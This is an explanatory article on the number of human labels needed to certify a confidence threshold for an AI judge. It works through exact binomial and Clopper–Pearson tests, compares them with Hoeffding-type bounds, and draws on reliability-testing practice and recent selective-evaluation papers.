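# How many human labels are needed to certify a confidence threshold for an AI judge

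## What does a certified confidence threshold promise, and which human labels count towards it?

An AI judge is a language model that gives a verdict on other models' outputs, most often on which of two answers to a question is better. Developers use AI judges to rank models on leaderboards, run benchmarks and supply preference signals for training, because collecting human opinions at that scale would cost too much. The verdicts stand in for human opinions but don't always match them. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) reports that GPT-4 agreed with the human label on about 78% of pairs from Chatbot Arena, a collection of real conversations in which users chose between two models' answers.

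The same paper, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025, introduced selective evaluation of AI judges, in which a judge's verdict is accepted only when some measure of its confidence is high enough. Otherwise the judge abstains. A modest set of human-labelled items is then used to prove statistically that the accepted verdicts agree with people at a rate the user chose beforehand. Those labels are the expensive part, and the number needed depends on what the user has to prove.

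### A running example

Suppose a company wants verdicts on a million pairs of chatbot answers. People have recorded which answer they prefer for 500 pairs picked at random. These 500 pairs are the calibration set, so n = 500. When several people label the same pair, the human label is the majority choice. The judge also gives a verdict on each of the 500 pairs, along with a confidence score that ranks verdicts from most to least trustworthy. In this example the score runs from 0.5 to 1.

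A threshold λ turns the score into a rule. At or above λ the system accepts the verdict; below it the judge abstains, and the pair can go to a person or to a stronger judge. Any threshold has a coverage c, the share of all items on which the system accepts the verdict, and a disagreement risk r, the true rate at which accepted verdicts differ from the human label. "True" here means over the whole population of pairs, so nobody ever observes r directly. What the company observes is something like this (the figures are invented):

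| Threshold λ | Accepted count m | Coverage | Disagreements | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 150 | 30% | 5 | 3.3% |
| 0.80 | 300 | 60% | 18 | 6.0% |
| 0.60 | 400 | 80% | 44 | 11.0% |
| 0.50 (never abstain) | 500 | 100% | 84 | 16.8% |

The company wants accepted verdicts to agree with people at least 90% of the time. At λ = 0.80 the observed disagreement is 6%, which looks comfortable, but 300 pairs are a sample and the true rate could be higher. Thresholds that rest on the observed rate alone often miss their target. Certification therefore uses an upper confidence bound, a value computed from the calibration set that lies above the true disagreement risk with some stated probability, say 95%. For 18 disagreements in 300 the exact binomial bound is about 8.8%. That is under 10%, so the company can certify 0.80, provided it had settled on 0.80 before looking at the labels.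 (Picking the best row of the table afterwards has a price of its own.)

### Two probabilities

In symbols, the guarantee is

$$P(\text{judge agrees with human} \mid \text{confidence} \ge \lambda) \;\ge\; 1-\alpha,$$

and this inequality has to hold with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set. Here α is the highest disagreement risk the user will allow, 0.10 in the example, and 1 − α is the agreement target. The confidence level is 1 − δ. The company chose 95%, so δ = 0.05.

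The 90% and the 95% refer to different things. The 90% applies to pairs of answers. If the certified threshold meets its target, the judge will settle about 600,000 of the million pairs, and no more than about 60,000 of those verdicts will differ from what people would have chosen.

The 95% refers to repeated draws of the calibration set. If a thousand companies each drew their own 500 pairs from the same population and followed the same procedure, on average at least 950 would avoid certifying a threshold whose true disagreement risk is above 10%. The rest, up to 50 on average, would certify a threshold that misses the target because their 300 or so accepted pairs happened to contain too few disagreements. No company can tell from its own data which group it is in. Strictly speaking, 95% is not the chance that a particular certified threshold meets the target, because once the labels are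 collected, that threshold has a fixed risk that is either above 10% or not.

Jung and colleagues ran roughly this thought experiment on real data. They split their data at random 1,000 times, calibrated on 500 labelled items each time with δ = 0.1, and counted how often the accepted verdicts on the remaining items met the target. On Chatbot Arena, the verdicts met an 85% target in 91.0% of splits, at 63.2% coverage. On TL;DR, a set of human-rated summaries, they met a 90% target in 90.8% of splits, at 55.7% coverage. Their system passed each item along a chain of three judges, cheapest first, so these coverages are for the whole chain. Both success rates are just above the 90% that δ = 0.1 requires, and the coverages are close to the 60% in the running example.

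This kind of promise is a high-probability guarantee. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) proves a weaker, average guarantee for its own method. It limits the disagreement risk averaged over calibration sets, but not the risk for the particular set used.

Even the high-probability version applies only to accepted verdicts as a group. In the table, the 150 pairs with scores of 0.95 or more contain 5 disagreements, while the 150 pairs between 0.80 and 0.95 contain 13, a rate of nearly 9%. A verdict that only just clears the threshold is therefore less reliable than the certificate's headline number suggests. The certificate also doesn't promise any coverage. If no threshold passes, the judge abstains on everything, and the guarantee holds trivially.

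### Why 500 labels are really 300

Abstaining to keep errors down is a much older idea than AI judges. In machine learning it is called selective classification, or the reject option, and Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, described it as already 60 years old. They ranked a trained image classifier's predictions by confidence and looked for a cut-off at which the error rate among accepted images would exceed a chosen limit with probability less than δ. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, they could guarantee 1% error with δ = 0.001 while classifying more than 78% of the images. Selective evaluation uses the same scheme, with a judge in place of the classifier and a human preference in place of the correct class. Geifman and El-Yaniv calibrated on about 5,000 labelled images, ten times the number of labels Jung and colleagues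 used.

In Geifman and El-Yaniv's proof, only labels on pairs that clear the threshold count. Suppose a company fixes λ = 0.80 before looking at any labels. Whether a pair clears that threshold depends on the question, the two answers and the judge, not on the human annotator's preference. So if the company draws 500 pairs at random and discards those below 0.80, the 300 that remain, say, are as good as 300 drawn at random from the pairs on which the system will accept verdicts in use. The company doesn't need to know in advance how many pairs will remain, because Geifman and El-Yaniv prove the bound for each possible number and then average over them.

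Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, apply the same reasoning to judges that check factual answers, and state it in terms of coin flips. Each accepted item is a flip that comes up "disagree" with probability r, independently of the others. The number of disagreements K among the m accepted items therefore follows a binomial distribution,

$$K \sim \text{Binomial}\big(m,\; r(\lambda)\big),$$

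and the observed rate is K/m. The total n appears nowhere. This remains true, as Badshah and colleagues show, when the system sends low-confidence items to a second round of judging with web search and a second threshold, so long as both thresholds are fixed beforehand.

The other 200 labels provide no evidence about the risk at 0.80, because the system will never issue the judge's verdicts on those pairs. The value of r(0.80) would be the same whether the judge agreed with people on all 200 pairs or on none. The pairs do help in estimating coverage, but that requires only their confidence scores. Their labels become useful only if the company considers a lower threshold. At 0.60, 100 of them would count towards the risk estimate.

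Each threshold thus has its own accepted count m, roughly the number of labels n times the coverage c, and its certificate depends on m. At 60% coverage, about 300 of 500 labels count towards the certificate. This number varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of about 11, so a company planning for 300 could plausibly get 280 or 320. At 30% coverage, only about 150 of the 500 count, and getting 300 would take about 1,000 labels.

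The guarantee holds only if the calibration items are drawn independently and at random from the same population as the items the judge will assess. If the calibration set contains only easy questions, or only last year's, the guarantee does not extend to a harder or newer mix.

### Where the confidence score comes from

The certificate uses the score only to sort items into accepted and rejected, so any number that ranks verdicts will work. Three such scores appear often in research on AI judges.

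The simplest confidence score is predictive probability, the probability that the model gives to its own verdict. If it gives a probability of 0.92 that the first answer is better, the score is 0.92. Jung and colleagues found that this score tends to overstate agreement with people. For GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, the average gap between the score and the actual agreement rate was about 22 percentage points.

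Their replacement is Simulated Annotators. The judge sees each pair several times, each time after a few example labels from a different person, and the score averages the resulting probabilities:

$$\text{confidence}(x) = \max_y \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} P\big(y \mid x,\ \text{examples from person } j\big).$$

Most of their experiments used N = 5 simulated people with five examples each. The score drops when the simulated people disagree. On the AlpacaEval test, the gap shrank to under 10 points. Examples with randomly assigned labels already brought it down to about 11 points, which suggests that most of the reduction comes from averaging over several prompts rather than from imitating real people. Still, the judge seems to abstain more on pairs that people disagree about. When Jung and colleagues had three to five people label each of a sample of Chatbot Arena pairs, an average of 90%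 sided with the majority on pairs where the judge gave a verdict, against 82% on pairs where it abstained.

The *SCOPE* paper introduced a third score, bidirectional preference entropy, to deal with a known weakness of judges, which often favour whichever answer comes first (or second). The judge sees the pair in both orders. Averaging its two probabilities for the same answer gives p̄, and the score is the entropy

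$$s = -\big[\bar p \ln \bar p + (1-\bar p)\ln(1-\bar p)\big].$$

The entropy is largest, about 0.69, when p̄ is one half. Take a judge that gives an answer probability 0.95 when it comes first and 0.35 when it comes second. Either order alone would look like a fairly firm preference, but p̄ is 0.65 and the entropy is about 0.65, close to the maximum. Probabilities of 0.95 and 0.91 in the two orders would give an entropy of about 0.25. High entropy means low confidence, so the system accepts verdicts with entropy below a cut-off instead of confidence above one. The rest of the method stays the same, because ranking by low entropy is the same as ranking by the larger of p̄ and 1 − p̄, which can serve as the confidence score directly.

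Researchers have not settled which confidence score ranks verdicts best. A common measure is the chance that a randomly chosen verdict that agrees with people scores higher than a randomly chosen one that does not, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, Jung and colleagues measured 0.72 for Simulated Annotators and 0.64 for predictive probability. In the *SCOPE* experiments, where the much smaller Qwen2.5-14B judged pairs from the MT-Bench benchmark, Badshah and colleagues measured 0.60 for Simulated Annotators, 0.70 for predictive probability and 0.78 for their entropy score. Both results can be right because the judges and benchmarks differ, but a user should probably not assume that a ranking found with one judge will hold for another.

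Higher confidence also doesn't guarantee higher agreement at every level. In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) grouped GPT-4's verdicts by confidence and found that the agreement rate does not always rise from one group to the next, whether confidence is measured by predictive probability or Simulated Annotators. This problem gets worse when the judge chooses among more than two answers, because the probability is spread over all of them. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of thresholds for Qwen2.5-72B choosing among summaries. The stricter threshold had the lower agreement rate in 14% of cases with five candidates and in 34% with twenty. They address this by first cutting the candidates to a shortlist, then applying the confidence threshold within it.

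None of this makes the certificate false for a threshold fixed in advance, because the binomial argument doesn't use the quality of the score. But a poor score reduces coverage. Disagreements are scattered among the high-confidence verdicts, so the company has to raise the threshold to reach 90% agreement, if it can reach it at all. Each increase leaves fewer labelled pairs above the threshold to show that agreement is that high.

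## How many labels does one threshold need at the very least?

The certificate for a threshold depends on the number of accepted calibration items, m, and the number of disagreements among them, k. If the company chooses the threshold before looking at any labels, it can decide whether to certify it by applying an exact test from elementary statistics to these counts. The same test gives the smallest m at which a threshold could pass.

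### The exact test

Suppose the company has settled on λ = 0.80. Since the number of disagreements among the m accepted pairs is binomial with rate r, the probability of k or fewer is

$$P\big(\text{Bin}(m,r)\le k\big)=\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{m}{i}\,r^{i}(1-r)^{m-i}.$$

The binomial coefficient counts the ways to place i disagreements among m items, and the other two factors give the probability of each placement.

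The company doesn't know r, but it wants to rule out values above α. It therefore does the calculation for the borderline case, r = α. If the true risk were exactly 10%, how often would 300 accepted pairs contain 18 disagreements or fewer? The sum comes to 0.0097, slightly under 1%. At any higher risk, so few disagreements would be rarer still. The company was willing to accept a 5% chance of a false certificate, so it certifies the threshold. In general, the rule is to certify if

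$$P\big(\text{Bin}(m,\alpha)\le k\big)\le\delta.$$

For each m, this rule sets a maximum number of disagreements. With 300 accepted pairs, α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, the maximum is 21, because at a true risk of 10%, 21 or fewer disagreements would occur 4.6% of the time and 22 or fewer would occur 7.0% of the time. If the true risk is above 10%, the company would wrongly certify the threshold only if it saw 21 or fewer disagreements, and the chance of that is below 4.6%.

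The 4.6% is below the permitted 5% because the number of disagreements must be a whole number. The difference can be larger. *Binomial Distribution* (Collins, 2010), a US Army Research Laboratory report on testing equipment, gives an example with 100 trials, a failure limit of 30% and a permitted error of 10%, where the test's actual error is 7.55%. The exact test is therefore a little stricter than the user requested, and never less strict.

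### The same test as an upper bound

Papers on AI judges usually describe this test through an upper confidence bound, which Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934. The one-sided version is

$$U(k,m)=\sup\{R:\ P(\text{Bin}(m,R)\le k)\ge\delta\},$$

the highest risk at which a count as low as k would still have probability δ or more. The company certifies if U is at or below α.

Both rules give the same answer. As R rises from 0 to 1, the probability of k or fewer disagreements falls steadily from 1 to 0 (as long as k is below m), so it crosses δ exactly once, at U. If α is at least U, the probability at α is δ or less and the exact test passes; if α is below U, the probability is above δ and the test fails. Collins derives the bound the same way, by collecting all the failure rates that the test would reject.

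Jung and colleagues write their bound in the form above. Badshah and colleagues compute it as a quantile of the beta distribution,

$$U(k,m)=\text{BetaInv}(1-\delta;\ k+1,\ m-k),$$

and prove that this bound covers the true risk with probability at least 1 − δ. Any spreadsheet can do either calculation. For the running example, BETA.INV(0.95, 19, 282) returns about 0.088, and BINOM.DIST(18, 300, 0.1, TRUE) returns 0.0097.

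A bound of 8.8% supports an agreement rate of 91.2%. The company may state that figure instead of 90%, because the bound is valid whatever value it takes. But the guarantee no longer applies if the company chooses δ, and therefore its confidence level, after seeing the count.

### The minimum with no disagreements

The smallest possible calibration set is one in which the judge agrees with people on every accepted item. With k = 0 the sum has a single term, (1 − α)^m, and the company can certify once this is no larger than δ. Solving for m gives

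$$m=\left\lceil\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}\right\rceil ,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. For 90% agreement at 95% confidence, ln 0.05 / ln 0.9 is 28.4, so the minimum is 29 accepted items.

| Agreement target | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11 | 14 | 21 |
| 85% | 15 | 19 | 29 |
| 90% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 95% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 99% | 230 | 299 | 459 |

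With fewer accepted items than this, the test can't pass, however good the judge is. Collins gives an example of a test that is too small, with 100 trials, a failure limit of 3% and a confidence level of 99%. If the true failure rate were 3%, there would still be a 0.048 probability of seeing no failures in 100 trials, which is above the permitted 0.01. The smallest sample that could pass is 152 trials.

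These minimums count only accepted pairs, so the number of labels needed is larger. A company needs about 49 labels to expect 29 accepted pairs at 60% coverage, and 97 at 30%. If the number of labels is fixed, the minimum also limits how low coverage can be. With 500 labels and a target of 99% agreement at 95% confidence, a threshold has to accept about 60% of the pairs, with no disagreements among them.

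The two percentages are easy to swap. A target of 90% agreement at 95% confidence takes 29 items, while 95% agreement at 90% confidence takes 45. The summary of the Collins report swaps them when it gives 29 trials with no failures, or 46 with one, for "95% reliability with 90% confidence". Those are the counts for 90% reliability at 95% confidence, and the correct ones are 45 and 77.

### Why agreement costs more than confidence

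Cutting α tenfold raises the minimum number of labels far more than cutting δ tenfold. At 95% confidence, raising the agreement target from 90% to 99% increases the minimum from 29 labels to 299. At a 90% agreement target, raising the confidence from 90% to 99% only doubles the minimum, from 22 to 44.

Each tenfold reduction in δ requires the same number of additional labels because, if the true risk were α, each further agreement would multiply the probability of an unbroken run of agreements by 1 − α. For α = 0.10 the factor is 0.9, so 22 agreements bring the probability under 10%, 44 bring it under 1%, and 66 bring it under 0.1%.

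A tighter target changes the factor itself. For α = 0.01 it is 0.99, so each agreement lowers the probability by only 1%. At that risk the judge would disagree with people about once in 100 accepted items, and a run of 30 or 50 agreements would be unremarkable. When α is small, ln(1 − α) is close to −α, and the formula becomes

$$m\approx\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\alpha}.$$

At 95% confidence the numerator is almost exactly 3, so the minimum is about 3/α, which statisticians call the rule of three. At 90% confidence the minimum is about 2.3/α. Halving the permitted risk α doubles the count, but halving δ adds only about 0.7/α, or 7 items when α is 0.10.

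Jung and colleagues built a chain of three judges and calibrated each at δ/3, so that the chance of any of the three failing stays within δ. With δ = 0.1 and a 90% target, this raises the minimum for each judge from 22 accepted items to 33. Even more labels are added because each judge needs its own 33, since each is calibrated only on items on which the earlier judges abstained.

Badshah and colleagues varied both settings for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, as it checked answers to questions from the TriviaQA trivia benchmark. They used 1,000 calibration items, labelled by another model that compared each answer with reference answers. With α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, the judge covered 63% of items. Cutting δ to 0.01 lowered coverage to 53%, while cutting α to 0.05 lowered it to 12%. These drops don't cleanly measure how many more labels a stricter setting needs, partly because the method searched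 over many thresholds. A stricter agreement target would also reduce coverage even with unlimited labels, since fewer of the judge's verdicts are that reliable. Still, the pattern fits the formula, in which raising confidence takes fewer extra labels than raising agreement.

### What each disagreement adds

Real judges do disagree with people, so the minima above are rarely enough. A judge with a true risk of 5% has less than a one in four chance of agreeing with people on all of 29 accepted items. The next table gives the number of accepted items needed when k of them are disagreements. Each heading gives the agreement target and then the confidence level.

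| Disagreements k | 90% / 90% | 90% / 95% | 95% / 90% | 95% / 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 29 | 45 | 59 |
| 1 | 38 | 46 | 77 | 93 |
| 2 | 52 | 61 | 105 | 124 |
| 3 | 65 | 76 | 132 | 153 |
| 4 | 78 | 89 | 158 | 181 |
| 5 | 91 | 103 | 184 | 208 |

To check the entry for two disagreements at 90% agreement and 90% confidence, add the probabilities of zero, one and two disagreements among 52 items when the risk is exactly 10%:

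$$0.9^{52}+52(0.1)(0.9^{51})+1326(0.1^2)(0.9^{50})\approx0.0042+0.0241+0.0683=0.0966.$$

The coefficient 1,326 is the number of ways to choose two items from 52. The total is just under 0.10, so 52 items are enough. The same sum for 51 items is 0.1039, which is too high.

In the 90%/90% column, the first disagreement requires 16 more accepted items, and each later one requires 13 or 14. This increment slowly approaches 1/α, or 10 items, as the counts grow. A larger sample can therefore pass with a higher observed disagreement rate, such as 5 in 91 (5.5%) compared with 1 in 38 (2.6%). At 95% confidence, 300 accepted items pass with 21 disagreements, or 7%. The observed rate must always be below α, but the gap shrinks as labels accumulate.

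In the running example, the company saw 5 disagreements among 150 accepted pairs at λ = 0.95. With five disagreements, certifying a 90% target at 95% confidence takes at least 103 labeled pairs, so this threshold would pass if the company had fixed it in advance. A 95% target takes at least 208, so the threshold would fail, even though the judge agreed with people on 96.7% of the pairs. If the true disagreement rate were exactly 5%, a sample of 150 would still contain five or fewer disagreements about 23% of the time.

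### The same tables in factories and arsenals

Engineers have used this arithmetic for about a century. In the 1920s, staff at Western Electric and Bell Telephone had to judge from small samples whether a shipment of components met a given quality level. Benedict (1968), in *Reliability-Confidence Combinations for Small-Sample Tests of Aerospace Ordnance Items*, traces the zero-failure formula to their work, citing the sampling inspection tables of Dodge and Romig. He writes it as

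$$R^{n}=1-\gamma,$$

where R is the reliability, n the number of items tested and γ the confidence. If R is the agreement target, γ is 1 − δ and n is the accepted count, this is the formula for a judge with no disagreements. Inspecting a sample and accepting the whole shipment when it contains few enough defects is acceptance sampling. In a judge's certificate, the population of accepted verdicts takes the place of the shipment, and each disagreement is a defect.

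Benedict worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where testing a device destroyed it and samples were expensive. He calculated that demonstrating 99.9% reliability would take about 1,200 tests even at 70% confidence. His report also shows that the same five tests without a failure demonstrate 90% reliability at 41% confidence or 50% reliability at 97% confidence, so an agreement rate means little without its confidence level.

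Manufacturers still use the formula, which they call the success-run theorem. Jose (2023) describes it as one of the most common justifications for sample sizes in pass/fail testing, and gives sample sizes of 22 for 90% reliability at 90% confidence and 59 for 95% reliability at 95% confidence. Test plans can also allow some failures, as in the table of disagreements above, and ASTM's guide to demonstrating reliability, *E3291-21* (2021), includes a symbol for the number allowed.

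Fewer tests are needed when the population is small. The binomial distribution assumes a population so large that removing a sample barely changes it. Darby (2010), in *Sample Sizes for Confidence Limits for Reliability*, a Sandia National Laboratories report, recalculated the minimum sample sizes for limited stockpiles of nuclear weapons. Showing 95% reliability at 90% confidence requires 45 tests without a failure for a large population, 41 for a population of 200, and 37 for a population of 100.

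A company with a million pairs can ignore this correction, but it could matter for a benchmark of a few hundred questions. Even there, it saves fewer labels than it seems to, because the certificate covers the whole pool, including the items people have already labelled. Someone who wants verdicts on the unlabelled items needs a guarantee for those items alone. Darby points out that if 37 items from a pool of 100 show no defects, the pool may still contain five, all among the 63 unlabelled items. The reliability of those 63 would then be only a little over 92%.

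### What 50 or 100 labels can certify

People often start with a batch of 50 or 100 labelled examples. Solving the zero-disagreement formula for the agreement rate shows that m accepted items can certify a rate of at most δ^(1/m). The table below lists these maximum rates, rounded down to a tenth of a percentage point.

| Labels | Coverage | Accepted items | Best agreement at 90% confidence | Best agreement at 95% confidence |
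|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 25 | 91.2% | 88.7% |
| 50 | 100% | 50 | 95.4% | 94.1% |
| 100 | 50% | 50 | 95.4% | 94.1% |
| 100 | 100% | 100 | 97.7% | 97.0% |

Certifying 90% agreement at 95% confidence takes at least 29 accepted pairs, even if the judge never disagrees with the human labels. Fifty labels at half coverage give only 25. With 100 labels at half coverage, the judge can disagree on at most one of the 50 accepted pairs. At full coverage, 100 labels allow up to four disagreements, but GPT-4's 78% agreement on Chatbot Arena would mean about 22.

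At the 6% disagreement observed in the running example, small batches support much weaker targets than they would with no disagreements. Three disagreements among 50 accepted pairs give an upper bound of 14.8% on the disagreement rate at 95% confidence, which supports a target of 85% agreement. Six among 100 give 11.5%, which is still too high for a 90% target. The company's 18 among 300 give 8.8%, which is low enough.

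## How many more labels do the Hoeffding and Hoeffding–Bentkus bounds ask for?

Much of the literature on certifying machine-learning models uses formulas that, unlike the exact binomial test, also cover errors that come in degrees. Many people learn these formulas first. In their tutorial *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), Angelopoulos and Bates call a formula based on Hoeffding's inequality the easiest choice, but add that more powerful ones exist. With agree/disagree labels, the Hoeffding formula can require five or more times as many labels as the exact test.

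Each formula gives a p-value, which the company compares with δ as in the exact test. The exact test's p-value is the binomial probability of k or fewer disagreements when the true risk is α. The other formulas' p-values are never smaller and usually larger, so the company needs more labels to bring them under δ. Below, r̂ = k/m is the observed disagreement rate, assumed to be less than α.

### Where the formulas come from

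Wassily Hoeffding published his inequalities in 1963. For agree/disagree labels the derivation is short. Let K be the number of disagreements in a random sample, and pick any positive number s. The quantity e^{s(k−K)} is at least 1 whenever K is k or less, and it is never negative. Its average is therefore at least the probability that K is k or less. Working out that average for a true risk of α gives

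$$P(K\le k)\;\le\;e^{sk}\,\big(1-\alpha+\alpha e^{-s}\big)^m .$$

This holds for every s, so one can use the s that makes the right-hand side smallest. The result is the sharper form of Hoeffding's inequality:

$$p=\exp\{-m\,h(\hat r,\alpha)\},\qquad h(\hat r,\alpha)=\hat r\ln\frac{\hat r}{\alpha}+(1-\hat r)\ln\frac{1-\hat r}{1-\alpha}.$$

The function h is the binary relative entropy. It is zero when the observed rate equals α and grows as the two move apart.

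The plain form replaces h with something simpler. As Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, point out, h is never less than 2(α − r̂)², so

$$p=\exp\{-2m(\alpha-\hat r)^2\}$$

is also a valid p-value, though a larger one. Its attraction is that anyone can solve it by hand. The matching upper confidence bound is the observed rate plus a margin that depends only on m and δ:

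$$\hat r+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}} .$$

Vidmantas Bentkus took a different route in 2004. His inequality covers any loss between 0 and 1, where a loss is a number recording how wrong a verdict was. It shows that agree/disagree losses are the worst case, up to a constant factor of e, about 2.72:

$$p=e\cdot P\big(\text{Bin}(m,\alpha)\le k\big).$$

If the losses don't add up to a whole number, k is their total rounded up. For agree/disagree labels, the Bentkus p-value is the exact test's p-value multiplied by e, so passing the Bentkus test at 90% confidence requires passing the exact test at δ = 0.1/e, or about 96.3% confidence.

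Bates and colleagues combined the two results in the Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value, which is the smaller of the sharper Hoeffding value and the Bentkus value. Taking the smaller is valid here because both are upper limits on the same probability, though taking the smaller of two p-values is normally invalid. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) then used the Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value as their standard for losses between 0 and 1 in *Learn then Test*, a general method for certifying settings of a trained model.

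### The counts side by side

The table gives the smallest accepted count at which each formula certifies a threshold. The first column lists the agreement target followed by the confidence level.

| Target / confidence | Disagreements k | Exact test | Hoeffding–Bentkus | Sharper Hoeffding | Bentkus alone | Plain Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 90% | 0 | 22 | 22 | 22 | 32 | 116 |
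| 90% / 90% | 1 | 38 | 47 | 47 | 50 | 135 |
| 90% / 90% | 2 | 52 | 65 | 65 | 65 | 153 |
| 90% / 90% | 3 | 65 | 80 | 82 | 80 | 170 |
| 90% / 90% | 4 | 78 | 94 | 97 | 94 | 187 |
| 90% / 90% | 5 | 91 | 108 | 112 | 108 | 203 |
| 95% / 95% | 0 | 59 | 59 | 59 | 78 | 600 |
| 95% / 95% | 5 | 208 | 240 | 249 | 240 | 787 |

With five disagreements at 90/90, the exact test passes at 91 accepted items, Hoeffding–Bentkus at 108 and plain Hoeffding at 203. At 60% coverage, these counts correspond to about 152, 180 and 339 labels. Plain Hoeffding requires 2m(0.1 − 5/m)² to reach ln 10, or about 2.303, where m is the number of accepted items. Hoeffding–Bentkus passes when either of its two parts does. The sharper Hoeffding form requires m·h to reach the same 2.303, and m·h is 2.295 at 111 items and 2.354 at 112. The Bentkus value must fall to 0.1 or below, and it is 0.102 at 107 items and 0.095 at 108.

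With no disagreements, Hoeffding–Bentkus costs nothing extra. When r̂ is zero, h(0, α) equals −ln(1 − α), and the sharper Hoeffding value becomes (1 − α)^m, the same as in the exact test. Plain Hoeffding gives exp(−2mα²) instead, so the minimum becomes

$$m=\left\lceil\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\alpha^2}\right\rceil .$$

The exact test's minimum sample size grows roughly as 1/α, while plain Hoeffding's grows as 1/α². Hoeffding therefore needs about 1/(2α) times as many items, which is five times as many at a 90% target, ten times at 95% and fifty times at 99%. To certify 99% agreement at 95% confidence, Hoeffding would need 14,979 accepted items with no disagreements, compared with 299 for the exact test.

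Comparing counts at the same k understates how many more labels the looser bounds need. Going from 91 items to 108 only works if the 17 additional items contain no disagreements, and a real judge will usually disagree with people on one or two of them. Holding the observed disagreement rate fixed is more realistic. If it stays at 6% and the company wants 90% agreement at 95% confidence, the exact test passes at about 170 accepted items (10 disagreements in 167). Hoeffding–Bentkus passes at about 250, the sharper Hoeffding bound at about 290, and plain Hoeffding at about 940. The factor of e in Hoeffding–Bentkus increases the number of labels by about half here, compared with about a fifth in the table.

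In the running example, the company had 18 disagreements among 300 accepted pairs.

| Method | p-value at α = 0.10 | Upper bound at 95% confidence | Certifies 90% agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact test | 0.010 | 8.8% | yes |
| Hoeffding–Bentkus | 0.026 | 9.5% | yes |
| Sharper Hoeffding | 0.047 | 9.9% | yes |
| Plain Hoeffding | 0.383 | 13.1% | no |

With plain Hoeffding, the company would have rejected a threshold that its 500 labels were quite enough to certify.

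### Why the exact test can't lose on agree/disagree labels

The exact p-value is the binomial probability, and each of the other three formulas gives a number at least that large. If any of them is at or below δ, the binomial probability is too. The exact test can therefore certify every threshold that Hoeffding or Hoeffding–Bentkus can certify on the same data, and often certifies thresholds that they cannot. *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction* (2026) gives the same result in terms of bounds, showing that the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound is never above the plain Hoeffding bound. Bates and colleagues write that for losses of 0 or 1 the exact result "should always be used".

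Plain Hoeffding is loose because it ignores how little a rare event varies. If a judge disagrees with people 10% of the time, each label has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, but Hoeffding's margin allows for 0.25, the largest variance possible for a quantity between 0 and 1. When the observed disagreement rate is close to α, the plain form therefore requires about 1/(4α(1 − α)) times as many items as the sharper one, or 2.8 times as many at a 90% target and 5.3 times at 95%. At a 50% target, the two would require nearly the same number.

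*False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) found the same gap in simulations as the algebra gives. Across 200 samples of 200 items each, with a true error rate of 10%, the 95% upper bound averaged 0.187 with plain Hoeffding and 0.143 with the exact method. Plain Hoeffding would need about 800 items per sample to average 0.143. The paper also considers splitting the permitted chance of a wrong certification evenly across 200 candidate thresholds. The exact test can then certify a 10% error limit from 73 accepted items with no errors, but plain Hoeffding can't do so even if a perfect detector accepts all 200 items.

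The exact bound's advantage over Hoeffding depends on the sample, so a single multiplier can mislead. *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (2026), which deals with systems that reuse stored answers, reports that the exact bound is roughly twice as tight as Hoeffding when errors are very rare. But with no errors in 300 items, the exact 95% bound is 1.0% and Hoeffding's is 7.1%, and the ratio between them keeps growing with larger error-free samples.

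Recent work on language models mostly uses the exact bound. Examples include the judge papers by Jung, Badshah and their colleagues; *SAFER* (2025), which filters sampled answers; and *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026). *Learn then Test* also switches to it when the loss is binary. To certify an image classifier that can abstain, Angelopoulos and colleagues drop the factor of e and use the plain binomial tail, with 5,000 calibration images from ImageNet, a 15% error limit and δ = 0.1. They also exclude any threshold that accepts fewer than 25 calibration images. Their experiments compare ways of handling many thresholds, not p-values, so they don't measure how much difference the factor of e would have made.

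### A language-model comparison that seems to favour Hoeffding

One comparison on language models appears to contradict this. In *COIN*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025) certified uncertainty thresholds for question answering with the Clopper–Pearson bound and, separately, with the plain Hoeffding bound. They ran five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on 10,956 multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA and 2,000 questions from TriviaQA. In each of 100 trials, they calibrated on half the questions with δ = 0.05 and tested on the other half.

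As expected, test error was just below the chosen limit with Clopper–Pearson and further below it with Hoeffding. Wang and colleagues also measured power, the share of correct answers in the test half that the system accepted. But on CommonsenseQA, power was generally higher with Hoeffding. For the model Vicuna-13B at a 25% error limit, it was 0.92 with Hoeffding, 0.13 higher than with Clopper–Pearson. They conclude that a different choice of bound can increase power.

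That can't be a real gain in accepted answers, because every threshold that passes with Hoeffding also passes with Clopper–Pearson on the same calibration data. Clopper–Pearson therefore accepts at least as many answers in every trial. The difference probably comes from the scoring, since Wang and colleagues recorded a trial's power as zero if its test error exceeded the limit. This penalises tighter bounds, which are meant to let the error get closer to the limit.

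A rough calculation suggests that the penalty is about the right size to explain the gap. At the chosen threshold, the Clopper–Pearson bound leaves a margin of about 1.64 standard errors between the observed calibration error and the limit. The test half has about as much sampling error as the calibration half, so the test error should exceed the limit in about 12% of trials. For Hoeffding at a 25% limit, the margin is about 2.8 standard errors, and this falls to about 2% of trials. The scoring alone would therefore put Clopper–Pearson about 9 points behind even if both versions accepted the same answers. With only 100 trials, the remaining difference could be noise.

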